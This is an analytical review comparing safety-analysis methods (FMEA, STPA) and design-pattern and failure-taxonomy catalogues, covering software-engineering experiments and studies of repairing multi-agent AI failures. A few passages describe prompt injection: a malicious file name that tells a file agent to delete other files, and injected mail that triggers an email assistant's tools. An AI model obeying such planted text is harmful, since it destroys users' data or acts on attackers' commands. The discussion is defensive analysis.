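The FMEA worksheet has no row for the budget draft, because no part failed. An experienced analyst could add "list goes out of date" under the listing tool, but would first have to think of the colleague, who isn't one of the parts. The STPA diagram from step 2 includes the colleague. Sulaman and colleagues mention the related limitation that an FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time. The draft disappears because of two events, neither of which would do any harm alone.

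STPA has gaps too. The diagram shows the storage service as a single box, so an analyst may overlook a shortcut that leads the delete tool out of the folder, or a backup job that stopped weeks ago. Step 4 does allow for broken components, and a thorough analyst would look inside the box, but FMEA makes this more likely because it requires the analyst to examine every part. STPA also has no step for ranking the results, so the personal data and the half-uploaded draft appear equally urgent.

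### Studies that compare FMEA and STPA

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The students formed three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft.

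| Method | Mean share of safety requirements found | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the most effective method, but they call it less efficient only because they measure efficiency by time alone. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced about 36% more, so it also produced slightly more per minute.

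These shares should be read with caution, however. They add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of everything the students wrote down, not of all the requirements they could have found. A method that produced a long list of minor requirements would therefore score well. There are also only three results per method, one from each group, and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

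Sulaman and colleagues used experienced analysts, but only one for each method. They studied a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes. One author had already analysed it with STPA, and another, who hadn't seen the results, carried out the FMEA. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, making 30 distinct hazards in all. The paper reports 13 hazards found by both methods, nine found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA. (Its hazard-by-hazard comparison lists 11 that only STPA found, because two of the STPA hazards each match two from the FMEA.)

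The result gives Leveson's main point weak support at best. Judging by the paper's percentages, STPA found only about two interaction hazards that FMEA missed, while FMEA found none that STPA missed. Both methods found software hazards, which some advocates of STPA had said FMEA couldn't do. STPA identified causes in more detail and covered late or missing signals more thoroughly, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to its keywords, such as "not provided". But each method had only one analyst, so some of the differences could be due to the analysts rather than the methods. Whether two FMEA teams would agree with each other is a separate problem.

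Of the 62 radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. A 2016 study applied both methods to the same treatment. FMEA gave 132 failure modes, and STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions with 472 scenarios that could cause them. Comparing these counts doesn't show which method is better, because a failure mode and a causal scenario are different things, and an analyst can split either into smaller pieces.

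Comparing the predictions with what later went wrong would be more useful. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinic that made this comparison for its FMEA after using a new treatment system for a year. Some of the original worries had not applied, and several failures had occurred that weren't on the worksheet, though an STPA might have missed them too.

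The two methods clearly find different things, so a team with the resources should probably use both. There is moderate evidence that STPA finds more, but very little on whether the additional findings prevent accidents.

### STPA on agents that use tools

Doshi and colleagues apply an adapted STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. Nobody attacks the agent and all three tools work, but its email to the user's colleagues reveals what the appointment is for.

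Their analysis starts with the people affected. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so another loss is a late update. From these they derive two requirements, and turn the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce on every tool call:

- An email must not contain event details that are private to people other than the recipient.
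- Every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each person attending.

The software can block a call, require one, allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by building a formal model of the system and having a program search it for sequences of calls that leaked private data. The program quickly found some without the rules, but found none with them. The search only covered sequences up to a fixed length, and the researchers have not yet built the software for real agents.

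A safeguard can easily cause another loss. For example, they suggest that a cautious developer could forbid the agent to send any email after listing events. But the agent has to list events to find a conflict, so this rule would probably also stop the notices the agent must send under the second requirement. Writing down both losses makes the clash easier to see.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a larger system, an AI company that uses a coding agent internally, which they reconstructed from public documents. They combined STPA with two related methods and found that delays in monitoring can make a correct intervention come too late to help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with hazard analysis. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, the software that validates its output, and the engineer on call. One hazard is that the tool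 emails a report before validation errors are resolved.

These are demonstrations by people who favour the method, and none compares it with a catalogue on the same agent. OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications includes the disclosure of sensitive information, which would have given the calendar's developers a starting point, but it wouldn't have pointed them to the email about the moved meeting. The main thing an analysis adds is probably the place in a particular system where a general risk becomes a real one.

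### The reply from catalogue users

The obvious objection is that STPA takes time and skill that most teams building agents don't have. A start-up that adds a tool to its agent every week can't spend a year on an analysis, as Foote and colleagues did when they used STPA to prepare for a new radiotherapy system. Seven people met for an hour each month and worked for several hours between meetings. They identified 119 control actions, from which they derived 496 unsafe control actions. Since STPA has no step for setting priorities, they added a check of how easily existing procedures would detect each problem, much like the detection score in FMEA, and this left 239 to deal with.

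John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, agrees that STPA takes skill. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. He has also developed a more formal version of step 4, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there (*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas, 2025). However, the students in the 2015 experiment had two hours of training in each method and found STPA about as easy to use as the others. It may be fairly easy to start using STPA but much harder to do it well.

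Language models could reduce the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can complete parts of an analysis with high accuracy. The team then has to check the model's work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* addresses the hazards that such a tool can itself create.

STPA also needs a reasonably stable model of the system. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 people who assess the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They liked the structure that FMEA and STPA provide, but doubted that either would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. They had spent only about 15 minutes on each method, so these are first impressions, but the difficulty is real. A developer can draw the control structure of the file agent in a few minutes,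 but a drawing of an agent that can install new tools and hand work to other agents may be out of date within hours. Doshi and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only agents built for one task.

Another reply is that STPA relies on a list too. Its four kinds of unsafe control action are a small taxonomy, and so are the guide words in HAZOP. 向山 (2025), a Japanese note on the method, warns that analysts who skip the four kinds and simply study the diagram may look at it from too few angles and leave large gaps. People make much the same argument for catalogues. Foote and colleagues even produced a catalogue during their analysis, when they noticed the same causes recurring and gave codes to twelve of them. The most common was "distraction or accidental omission".

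The reply is correct, but it doesn't weaken Leveson's argument much. The four kinds of unsafe action apply to any command in any system, so they don't go out of date when somebody invents a new tool. A list of known agent failures is more specific, so it is quicker to use but more likely to leave something out.

Looking up a known failure is faster than rediscovering it. An STPA of the coding agent from scratch would probably turn up the endless retry, as a command applied for too long, but a developer with a checklist would find it in a minute. Some failures would be hard to discover by studying a diagram. The file agent reads the names of the files it lists, and a malicious file name could contain an instruction to delete everything else. An analyst who had never heard of prompt injection could draw the control structure perfectly and still miss this in step 4.

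## Do catalogues improve practice? The evidence from software engineering

Programmers have had design pattern catalogues since 1994, so researchers have had time to test them. Supporters claim that catalogues help people communicate, speed up work, and lead to a better product. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. For example, two engineers who know a pattern's name may understand each other immediately, but still agree to use the pattern where it makes the program worse.

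Most of the experiments measure how quickly and correctly people maintain programs that someone else wrote. *An Empirical Assessment of the Software Design Pattern Concept* (Zhang, 2011) reviewed the experiments on object-oriented patterns and found that none had people develop new software. There is therefore very little evidence on whether catalogues help people choose a design, which is what they are mainly for.

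### Four programs on paper

The best-known experiment, published in 2001 as *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions*, involved 29 professional software engineers at a company in Munich. Prechelt, Unger and colleagues wrote two versions of each of four small C++ programs, one with a design pattern and one with a simpler design that did only what the program needed. Each engineer changed two of the programs, took a short course on patterns, and then changed the other two. They worked from printouts and wrote their solutions by hand.

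Each program tested a different pattern:

- Observer lets parts of a program subscribe to news from another part. The program displayed stock trades, and the engineers had to add a second display.
- Visitor keeps an operation, such as printing, separate from the data it works on. The program printed logical formulas, and the engineers had to make it evaluate them.
- Decorator wraps a component in layers that each add one function. The program sent data, with optional logging, compression and encryption, and the engineers had to add error correction.
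- Abstract Factory puts the creation of related objects in one place. The program drew graphics on two kinds of display, and the engineers had to add a plotter.

Decorator did best. Engineers working with it added the error correction in 28.8 minutes on average, compared with 46.2 for the simpler version. None of the engineers with Decorator made a mistake, while 13 of the 15 with the simpler version did. But Decorator also made the program easier to misuse. In another task, the engineers had to create a channel with both compression and encryption. Six of the 14 with Decorator got it wrong, and nobody with the simpler version did. Decorator requires the programmer to nest the layers in the right order, whereas the simpler version only needs the right settings.

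The Observer pattern had the worst results. Before the course, engineers whose program used the pattern took 46.6 minutes to add the display, and those without it took 18.5. The course narrowed the gap to 20 minutes versus 16.2. Engineers with the pattern did better when the task was to let displays join while the program was running, but Prechelt and colleagues call that comparison "clearly unfair" because the pattern version could already do this. Those engineers took 15 minutes on average to realise that no change was needed.

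Prechelt and colleagues describe the effect of Visitor as neutral, which seems too favourable. After the course, engineers with Visitor took 42.4 minutes and those without it took 29.5, a statistically significant difference. Before the course, engineers with Visitor did slightly better, but that could easily be chance. Abstract Factory made little difference.

They conclude that a developer in doubt should usually choose the pattern, because new requirements often turn up and the extra flexibility will then be useful. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't support it, because they deliberately left out unexpected requirements.

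### The same programs on real computers

Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004), in *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*, repeated the experiment with 44 paid participants, of whom 39 were professionals from 11 companies and five were students. The programs were nearly identical, and the same teacher taught the same course. This time the participants had to write code that ran, and the researchers saved a copy each time someone compiled it.

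The table gives the mean time in minutes for the main change to each program. The first number in each pair is for the version with the pattern and the second is for the simpler version.

| Pattern | 2001, before course | 2001, after course | 2004, before course | 2004, after course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 47 / 19 | 20 / 16 | 22 / 14 | 14 / 26 |
| Visitor | 47 / 52 | 42 / 30 | 108 / 129 | 99 / 86 |
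| Decorator | 28 / 47 | 30 / 46 | 65 / 63 | 33 / 69 |
| Abstract Factory | 41 / 36 | 34 / 28 | 78 / 91 | 127 / 105 |

The Observer pattern now helped people who had taken the course. They added the display in about half the time. The second task was to let the user choose the displays, and they took 15 minutes while the comparison group took 50. Part of that difference arose because two people in the comparison group lost time to a stray brace and array syntax.

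The Decorator pattern halved the time people took, but only after the course. Everyone who worked with it produced a fully correct solution to the main task, with or without the course.

The Visitor times mean little, because only six of the 21 people with the Visitor version got a correct or almost correct result. Most of them changed the data classes directly instead of using the pattern, although the program contained two working examples of it. After the course, four out of ten tried to use it, and one succeeded. The participants had rated the course above four out of five, so people can enjoy learning about a pattern and still be unable to apply it.

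Recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, also made that program difficult. Both versions relied on it, and the saved copies show that many participants struggled with it. But after the course, the group with the simpler version averaged 4.6 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.0 for the Visitor group.

### Why the results differed

The 2001 and 2004 experiments disagree most obviously on Observer, which slowed trained engineers down in the first and sped them up in the second. Vokáč and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data with their own statistical model and the disagreement remained, so the difference in statistical methods doesn't explain it. Part of the reason may be that engineers worked on paper in 2001 and on computers in 2004. On a computer, an engineer can call the pattern's "subscribe" function and see whether a display appears, without having to trace the whole mechanism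 as they would on paper.

Chance probably played a part too. Each mean in the table comes from roughly six to eleven people, so one slow worker can change it a lot. In 2004, one participant didn't recognise the Observer and built a second one. Without that person, the two groups took almost the same time before the course. The effect of the course is also uncertain, because different people worked on each program before and after the course, and the second session was always in the afternoon, when people may have been tired.

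A group of universities then agreed to run the experiment at several sites and pool their data. Their plan, set out in Freie Universität Berlin's *Replication of "PatMain"*, kept the programs with Decorator and Abstract Factory but dropped Observer as "relatively uninteresting" and Visitor as "overly difficult". The earlier experiments had disagreed most about Observer and Visitor, so the new data couldn't resolve those disagreements.

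Some of the data were also poor. Juristo and Vegas's *Design Patterns in Software Maintenance* reports that the Madrid site started with eight master's students and lost the data of two. Three of the remaining six had recorded times of under ten seconds for adding the plotter, which took more than an hour on average in 2004. Juristo and Vegas acknowledge that some of the times are inaccurate. Their results were inconsistent with the original experiment, but data this poor are little evidence against it. The team at Brigham Young University, whose results partly confirmed and partly contradicted the original, said that "the patterns question remains wide open," as quoted in FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

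The pooled analysis was more informative. Wilson (2016), in *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment Using Moderator Variables*, presents the findings of Krein, Prechelt and colleagues from 126 participants at five universities and 12 companies. Decorator was better than the simpler design if the developer already knew something about the pattern. Abstract Factory was mostly equivalent to the simpler design, and developers needed more knowledge or experience to benefit from it. Differences in experience and pattern knowledge explained enough of the disagreement between sites to allow these conclusions. The researchers looked for these explanations after seeing the data, so they are a good hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

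### Names in comments and conversations

The experiments so far compare different designs. To test whether a pattern's name is useful in itself, researchers have to hold the design constant and vary only what people know about it.

*Two controlled experiments assessing the usefulness of design pattern documentation* (Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, 2002) tested pattern documentation in the form of code comments. All participants received well-commented programs that contained patterns, but only some received extra comment lines that pointed the patterns out. According to Zhang, 74 students in the first experiment worked in Java, and 22 in the second worked in C++. The extra comments helped participants make some changes considerably faster and others more accurately, depending on the program. Prechelt, Unger and Schmidt report that, among the 22 students, those with the extra comments made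 one change faster and with fewer errors, while the results for the other change were inconclusive, presumably because it was too hard.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of catalogues. Comments are messages between developers, so it supports the claim that catalogues help communication, and it shows that better communication can make work faster and more accurate. The comments also take little effort to write. However, they gave those students more information as well as a name, and a plain description of the same structure might have helped just as much.

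Unger and Tichy (2000), in *Do Design Patterns Improve Communication?*, recorded the conversations of pairs of graduate students working on the design of existing programs, and compared pairs who shared a knowledge of patterns with pairs who didn't. The pairs with shared knowledge spent less of their conversation on explanations and contributed more equally to the design work. A more balanced conversation is a benefit, particularly for a junior engineer, but it doesn't show that the pairs produced better designs.

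### What the reviews concluded

Zhang and Budgen (2012), in *What Do We Know about the Effectiveness of Software Design Patterns?*, searched for studies of the Gang of Four's patterns published up to the end of 2009. Only ten of the 611 candidate papers reported suitable experiments, with 11 experiments between them. Zhang and Budgen also included seven less rigorous reports of developers' experience. They found no firm support for any of the general claims made for patterns, but some support for patterns as a framework for maintenance.

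Zhang's thesis, which covers much of the same evidence, is more favourable to patterns. Zhang counts several general claims as supported, including the claim that patterns encourage good practice. But part of the support is untested advice from Prechelt and colleagues about unexpected requirements. The rest comes from an experiment in which Ellis and colleagues (2007) gave 12 programmers tasks that used either the Factory pattern or an ordinary constructor, the standard way to create an object. The programmers found the pattern harder to use in every context, and Ellis and colleagues recommended the alternatives. This is odd evidence in favour of patterns, and the 2012 review's more cautious verdict is easier to defend.

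The evidence on product quality is also weaker than it first looks. In the largest experiment that Zhang describes, Ng and colleagues (2007) asked 215 undergraduates to change three Java programs. Students who used the patterns in the code delivered fewer faults. But the students chose whether to use the patterns, and better programmers may have been more likely to do so.

Zhang also surveyed people who knew the patterns well, many of whom had written research papers about them, and received 206 usable responses. Respondents rated Composite, Observer and Abstract Factory as the most useful. Visitor and Singleton appeared among both the most and the least useful. Singleton ensures that a program creates only one object of a given kind. Some respondents called it an anti-pattern, and Erich Gamma, one of the Gang of Four, has said that he was in favour of dropping it.

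Catalogues are often intended for beginners, but findings conflict on whether patterns help them. Zhang and Budgen found some indication that patterns don't help novices learn about design. In one study, final-year students had trouble fitting patterns into their first design diagrams. But an O'Reilly book chapter cites some evidence from the experiments on comments and conversation that patterns help weaker designers catch up. Both could be right, because a beginner may well benefit when a colleague points out a pattern already in the code, yet still not know when to choose one.

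Budgen (2013), in *Design patterns*, reached much the same conclusion as the 2012 review. After adding two surveys to the review of the literature, Budgen found only limited evidence that the Gang of Four's patterns transfer design knowledge or lead to better designs.

### Security patterns

Security patterns are the closest precedent for agent safety, because they are meant to help designers who aren't security experts prevent harm. Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen (2015) tested this in *Do Security Patterns Really Help Designers?* They had 32 teams of master's students design a realistic banking system, some with a catalogue of security patterns and some without. They detected no difference between the two groups in the security of the designs or the productivity of the teams. The teams still preferred to work with the patterns.

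The experiment doesn't prove that security patterns are useless. With only thirty-two teams, it could have missed a modest benefit, and professionals might make better use of a catalogue than students. But it covers the design stage, which the maintenance studies leave out, and it measures product quality directly. It also shows why a team's enthusiasm for a catalogue is poor evidence that the catalogue works.

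In an earlier experiment, *Does Organizing Security Patterns Focus Architectural Choices?* (2012), the same research group gave 90 master's students a collection of security patterns, and some of the students also received annotations to help them choose. The annotations reduced the number of patterns that students considered before settling on one, but not the time they spent choosing. The decision model in Liu and colleagues' agent catalogue has a similar purpose, and it may also narrow the search without making it quicker.

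### Code smells and file size

The case for anti-patterns rests on the assumption that the practices they describe do harm. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013) tested a version of this assumption in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*. They hired six professional developers to maintain four Java systems that did the same job but came from different companies. Each developer worked for three to four weeks, and together they changed 298 files while software recorded how long they spent on each one.

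Smelly files tend to be long, and long files take more work whether they smell or not. Suppose that files with a certain smell average 600 lines and take an hour to change, while other files average 200 lines and take 20 minutes. The smell appears to triple the effort. But both kinds of file take ten minutes per hundred lines, so the smell has added nothing. (These numbers are invented.) To separate the two effects, an analyst can fit a model which, in simplified form, is

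$$\text{effort} = a + b \times \text{size} + c \times \text{changes} + d \times \text{smells}$$

and check whether $d$ is greater than zero. Once Sjøberg and colleagues had adjusted for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 smells they studied was significantly associated with more effort. One of them, a class that ignores much of what it inherits from its parent, was associated with less. They suggest that developers would save more effort by keeping code small and reducing the number of changes than by removing smells.

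Adjusting for file size and number of changes could hide some real harm. If a smell causes developers to write longer files or to change the same file repeatedly, the adjustment removes that part of its effect. The study also measured only effort, so it doesn't show whether smells lead to more faults. Even so, it is a good reason to doubt the agent smell counts described earlier. An agent's instruction file with "context bloat" is long by definition, and a researcher who found that such agents fail more often would need to check whether they also had harder tasks.

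### Tests planned from a defect taxonomy

Felderer and Beer have studied what happens when testers use a defect taxonomy to plan their work. Their method uses the categories before testing, whereas Orthogonal Defect Classification labels defects already found. A team using the method lists the kinds of defect its product is likely to have, links each requirement to the relevant kinds, and designs tests to look for them. Important requirements prone to serious kinds of defect get more thorough tests.

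*Using Defect Taxonomies to Improve the Maturity of the System Test Process* (2013) compared two projects at a public health insurer, one that used a defect taxonomy in system testing and one that didn't. The project with the taxonomy needed fewer test cases and found more failures per test case.

This is evidence that the method makes testing more efficient, but it doesn't show whether the software was better. A team that runs 100 tests and finds 20 failures has a rate of 0.2 per test. If it drops the 40 least productive tests and finds 18 failures with the other 60, the rate rises to 0.3, but two more failures reach users. The comparison also involves only one project of each kind, and the one with the taxonomy may have had more failures to find. Its advantage over the student experiments is that real testers were working on a real product.

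### What transfers to agents

The findings on communication should transfer best, because they concern people. An engineer who takes over someone else's agent is in much the same position as the students who received the programs with pattern comments, so a comment that identifies a pattern in the harness will probably help as much as it would in other software.

The findings on speed apply to agent catalogues provided that users know the patterns. Decorator and Observer most reliably helped people who knew something about them, and Prechelt and colleagues warn that patterns may become less useful once a catalogue is too large for programmers to know all of it. The Gang of Four listed 23 patterns, and about half of the engineers in Munich knew none of them beforehand. Some agent catalogues list 46 or 60, and the profession has had only a year or two to learn their names.

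The Visitor result is the most worrying for safety. Most participants worked around the pattern, and some still got the program to do what the task required. That does little harm in a program that prints formulas. But suppose an email assistant uses the plan-then-execute pattern, which fixes its tool calls before it reads any mail. A new engineer who doesn't recognise the pattern adds a feature that calls a tool directly after a message arrives. The feature works and the tests pass, but injected text can now trigger an action the pattern was meant to prevent. A comment that names the pattern and explains why it is there would be an easy precaution.

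Claims about the quality of the product transfer least, because an agent can behave differently each time it runs. Vokáč and colleagues could compile a solution, run it and grade it. An agent that passes a test once may fail the same test an hour later, so researchers have to compare rates of success. If two designs succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each has $n$ independent runs, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

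$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Suppose that a pattern raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70%. With 20 runs of each design, the standard error of the difference is 15 percentage points, so the measured improvement could easily be zero or twice its true size. With 400 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points, and the improvement is clear. Rare failures are even harder to measure. An agent that leaks data in one run out of a hundred has a 37% chance of completing a hundred test runs without a leak.

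## Do catalogues improve AI agents?

To test catalogues on agents, researchers usually either use a failure taxonomy to guide repairs or build an agent that follows a design pattern and measure how it performs. These tests can show that a repair or pattern works, but they rarely show whether anyone needed the catalogue to find it.

### Repairs guided by MAST

In ChatDev, a group of agents that imitates a software company, the "chief product officer" sometimes ended a discussion before settling every constraint with the "chief executive". Cemri and colleagues, who built the MAST taxonomy, rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion. They also told the reviewing agents to look for edge cases in the task. The share of tasks that ChatDev completed rose by 9.4 percentage points.

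Their other repair raised ChatDev's score by 15.6 points. The main text describes it as an added check of the overall goal, but the appendix describes a bigger change, in which the work repeats until the "chief technology officer" confirms that the program satisfies every review or the number of rounds reaches a cap.

| System and tasks | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
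| ChatDev, 32 programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The test used only 32 programs, so the headline gains amount to three and five extra programs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the larger difference is about 12 points, so chance could easily account for it. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, neither repair added more than two points. Cemri and colleagues don't regard the improvements as substantial.

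The results for AG2 are more reliable because the researchers ran each version six times. Prompting the agent to verify its answer added about five points with either model. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier helped about as much with GPT-4o but made no significant difference with GPT-4, so a repair that works with one model may do little with another.

### Whether the taxonomy was needed

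Nobody tried to repair these systems from the same traces without MAST, so the experiments can't show what the taxonomy contributed. Reading the traces seems to have mattered more than counting the labels. The first ChatDev repair addresses "disobey role specification", a failure that makes up only 1.5% of MAST's labels and doesn't appear in the comparison of ChatDev's successful and failed runs.

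Besides asking for verification, the new AG2 prompt told the agent what to answer if a problem lacked necessary data. The original prompt had no such instruction. If some of the 200 problems lacked necessary data, this instruction alone could explain part of the gain.

Cemri and colleagues relabelled the runs after the repairs and concluded that the new structures reduced failures more than the new prompts in both systems. But in AG2, the new prompt gave the higher success rate with GPT-4, and the two repairs had about the same success rate with GPT-4o. A team that judged its repairs by the drop in failure labels could therefore have chosen the one with the lower success rate.

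Two later studies compare agents with and without a taxonomy. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on 50 software bugs with different kinds of feedback. The agent fixed 60% with free-text reflections on its failures, 68% with MAST, and 70% with AdaMAST, a taxonomy that software derives from the agent's own traces. The results for the two taxonomies differ by only one bug, so most of the gain came from having any taxonomy. The agent with AdaMAST also had to review its work at set points, including just before submission. If the agent with free-text reflections had no such reviews, they may explain part of the gain.

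The other study, *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), presents software that rewinds a failed run to an earlier step, adds a suggestion, and lets the agents continue for a few steps. A judge model scores the result, using MAST's 14 failure modes as a checklist, and the software decides which attempts to pursue. Removing the checklist lowered the success rate from 30.3% to 25.8%, a difference of about three tasks out of 66.

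Both results favour the taxonomy, but by only a few tasks each.

### Why a successful rerun may be luck

An agent that fails a task today may succeed tomorrow without any repair. Suppose it fails nine times in ten. The chance that at least one of three reruns succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

A tool that added useless advice before each rerun would therefore seem to repair more than a quarter of such failures.

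In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable agents are. They ran three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, on 200 difficult web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. This happened even though they had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero.

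A rerun can also pass for the wrong reason. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. Under two methods that prompted them to reconsider their answer, the agents reported that they couldn't determine the rate. In a plain rerun, they guessed 30% based on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted that answer as correct, so the plain rerun was the only method credited with repairing the failure.

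### Replaying the recorded steps

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to distinguish the effect of a repair from luck. It records every model reply and tool result during a run. If a run went wrong at step six, SymTrace restarts the agents, checks that each request they make in steps one to five matches the original, and returns the recorded result. At step six it adds a repair instruction, and the agents run live from there. Any change in the outcome must then come from step six or later.

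Replay doesn't remove all randomness, because the live steps can still vary. When the researchers replayed failures without a repair, the same failure came back 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. The improvement is modest partly because SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded steps in 71% of the cases. Replay also returns the record of an action without repeating its effects on an outside website, which matters if a later step depends on them.

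The 536 failures form a dataset called SymFail. Human annotators marked the step where each run went wrong and assigned one or more of four categories adapted from MAST's most common failure modes: breaking a task constraint, repeating work without progress, continuing despite an unresolved error, and acting inconsistently with a plan or the evidence.

Luan and colleagues then compared six ways to repair the failures. The first three in the table restart the whole task, and the others replay the run up to a chosen step.

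| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun with self-reflection | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Generic instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Generic instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Targeted instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

The targeted method repaired 108 failures, compared with 37 for plain reruns, and did best in all three frameworks. The result at random steps suggests that few of the 108 repairs were due to luck. Self-reflection and the critic did no better than a plain rerun, but they had only the failed run's final answer to work from, with no record of what went wrong earlier.

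The reruns may be a weaker comparison than they seem. In CrewAI they repaired seven of 184 failures, so the other 177 should have had three attempts each, or 531 attempts. But the researchers logged only 254 API calls for the reruns, so either the log is incomplete or many attempts stopped before making a call. The targeted method used 466 logged calls in the same framework, so its single attempt didn't necessarily take fewer calls than the reruns. Its advantage over the random-step method is more trustworthy because both methods used the same replay procedure.

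### Location, evidence and label

The targeted method uses fixed rules and a judge model to find a suspicious step. One rule flags an answer that depends on a tool when no tool call has succeeded. The software then tells the agents which step to reconsider, which of the four categories applies, and what evidence the rules found. At a random step, the software tells the agents only to check the task requirements and correct any problem.

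The two methods therefore differ in the location, the category and the evidence. Together these differences produce a gain of about 16 points, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show how much comes from choosing the step and how much from giving better guidance. Separating the two would take at least two more versions, one with the generic instruction at the suspicious step and one with the right evidence but the wrong category. The category label probably contributes least, because evidence that the agent answered without any successful tool call already shows what to fix, whatever the category is called. However, the rules that find the step are organised by category, so the taxonomy may still have helped to locate the failure.

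*Doctor-RAG* (2026) measures the effect of locating a failure separately from the effect of categorising it, in agents that search documents to answer questions. Repairing every run from the start instead of from the point of failure reduced the improvement in exact answers by 5 to 9 points. Using one generic repair for every kind of failure reduced it by 7 to 11 points. The category matters here because it determines the repair. For example, an answer in the wrong format needs reformatting, but the generic repair sometimes searched the documents again instead.

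### Labels in diagnosis

*Diagnosing with Insights* tests whether a taxonomy helps a model find the step where an agent failed. When GPT-4o read a whole trace at once, it found the right step in 2.09% of cases without the taxonomy and 2.80% with it. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 3.30% and 3.63%. Giving the models the correct answer to the agent's task didn't help either.

A tool called AgentScope used the same categories and reached about 30% with both models. It turns the trace into a graph that records the purpose, action and result of each step, runs a separate check for each failure mode, and chooses the failure that best explains the outcome. A category seems much more useful as a specific check than as a name in a prompt, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the graph.

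The test favours AgentScope, because the researchers created the 303 failures by injecting errors from the same taxonomy. On traces from an independent dataset, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did no better than a model that read the trace step by step. The study also doesn't measure whether a better diagnosis leads to a better agent.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, ran a cleaner test of the labels in mathematics. They collected wrong answers from small models, labelled each with its failure modes, and wrote a critique of it. They then chose five of these examples to match the failures a larger model was likely to make, and put them in its prompt. As a control, they shuffled the labels so that the model got the same kind of examples, but poorly matched.

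On MATH, a test with 5,000 problems, the larger model scored 84.0% with the true labels, 81.6% with shuffled labels, and 80.5% with ordinary worked examples. Accurate labels were therefore worth 2.4 points. Wu and colleagues also varied the number of categories. The score was 82.7% with 8 categories, 84.0% with 20 and 83.3% with 45. Broad categories lose detail, while narrow ones leave too few examples in each. (The scores on smaller tests are less reliable. They report 24.6% on the 2025 AIME contest, which isn't possible with one answer to each of its 30 problems.)

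These models answered single questions and used no tools, so the best number of categories for an agent could be quite different. In a related result from *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies*, arranging AdaMAST's categories by the type of fix they need, instead of using a flat list, raised scores by 3.3 and 1.7 points on two question sets, but neither difference was conclusive.

### Repairs without failure categories

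Some of the largest improvements come from software that doesn't classify failures. *Dittany* (2026) tracks which requirements of a task the agents have met, which results it has accepted, and how these depend on one another. When part of a run fails, it identifies what is still missing and has the agents redo only that. Across 9,000 tasks, accuracy rose from 58.01% to 84.76%, for about 18% more tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for). Reflexion, in which an agent writes feedback to itself, reached 63.48%. The taxonomy studies used different tasks, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

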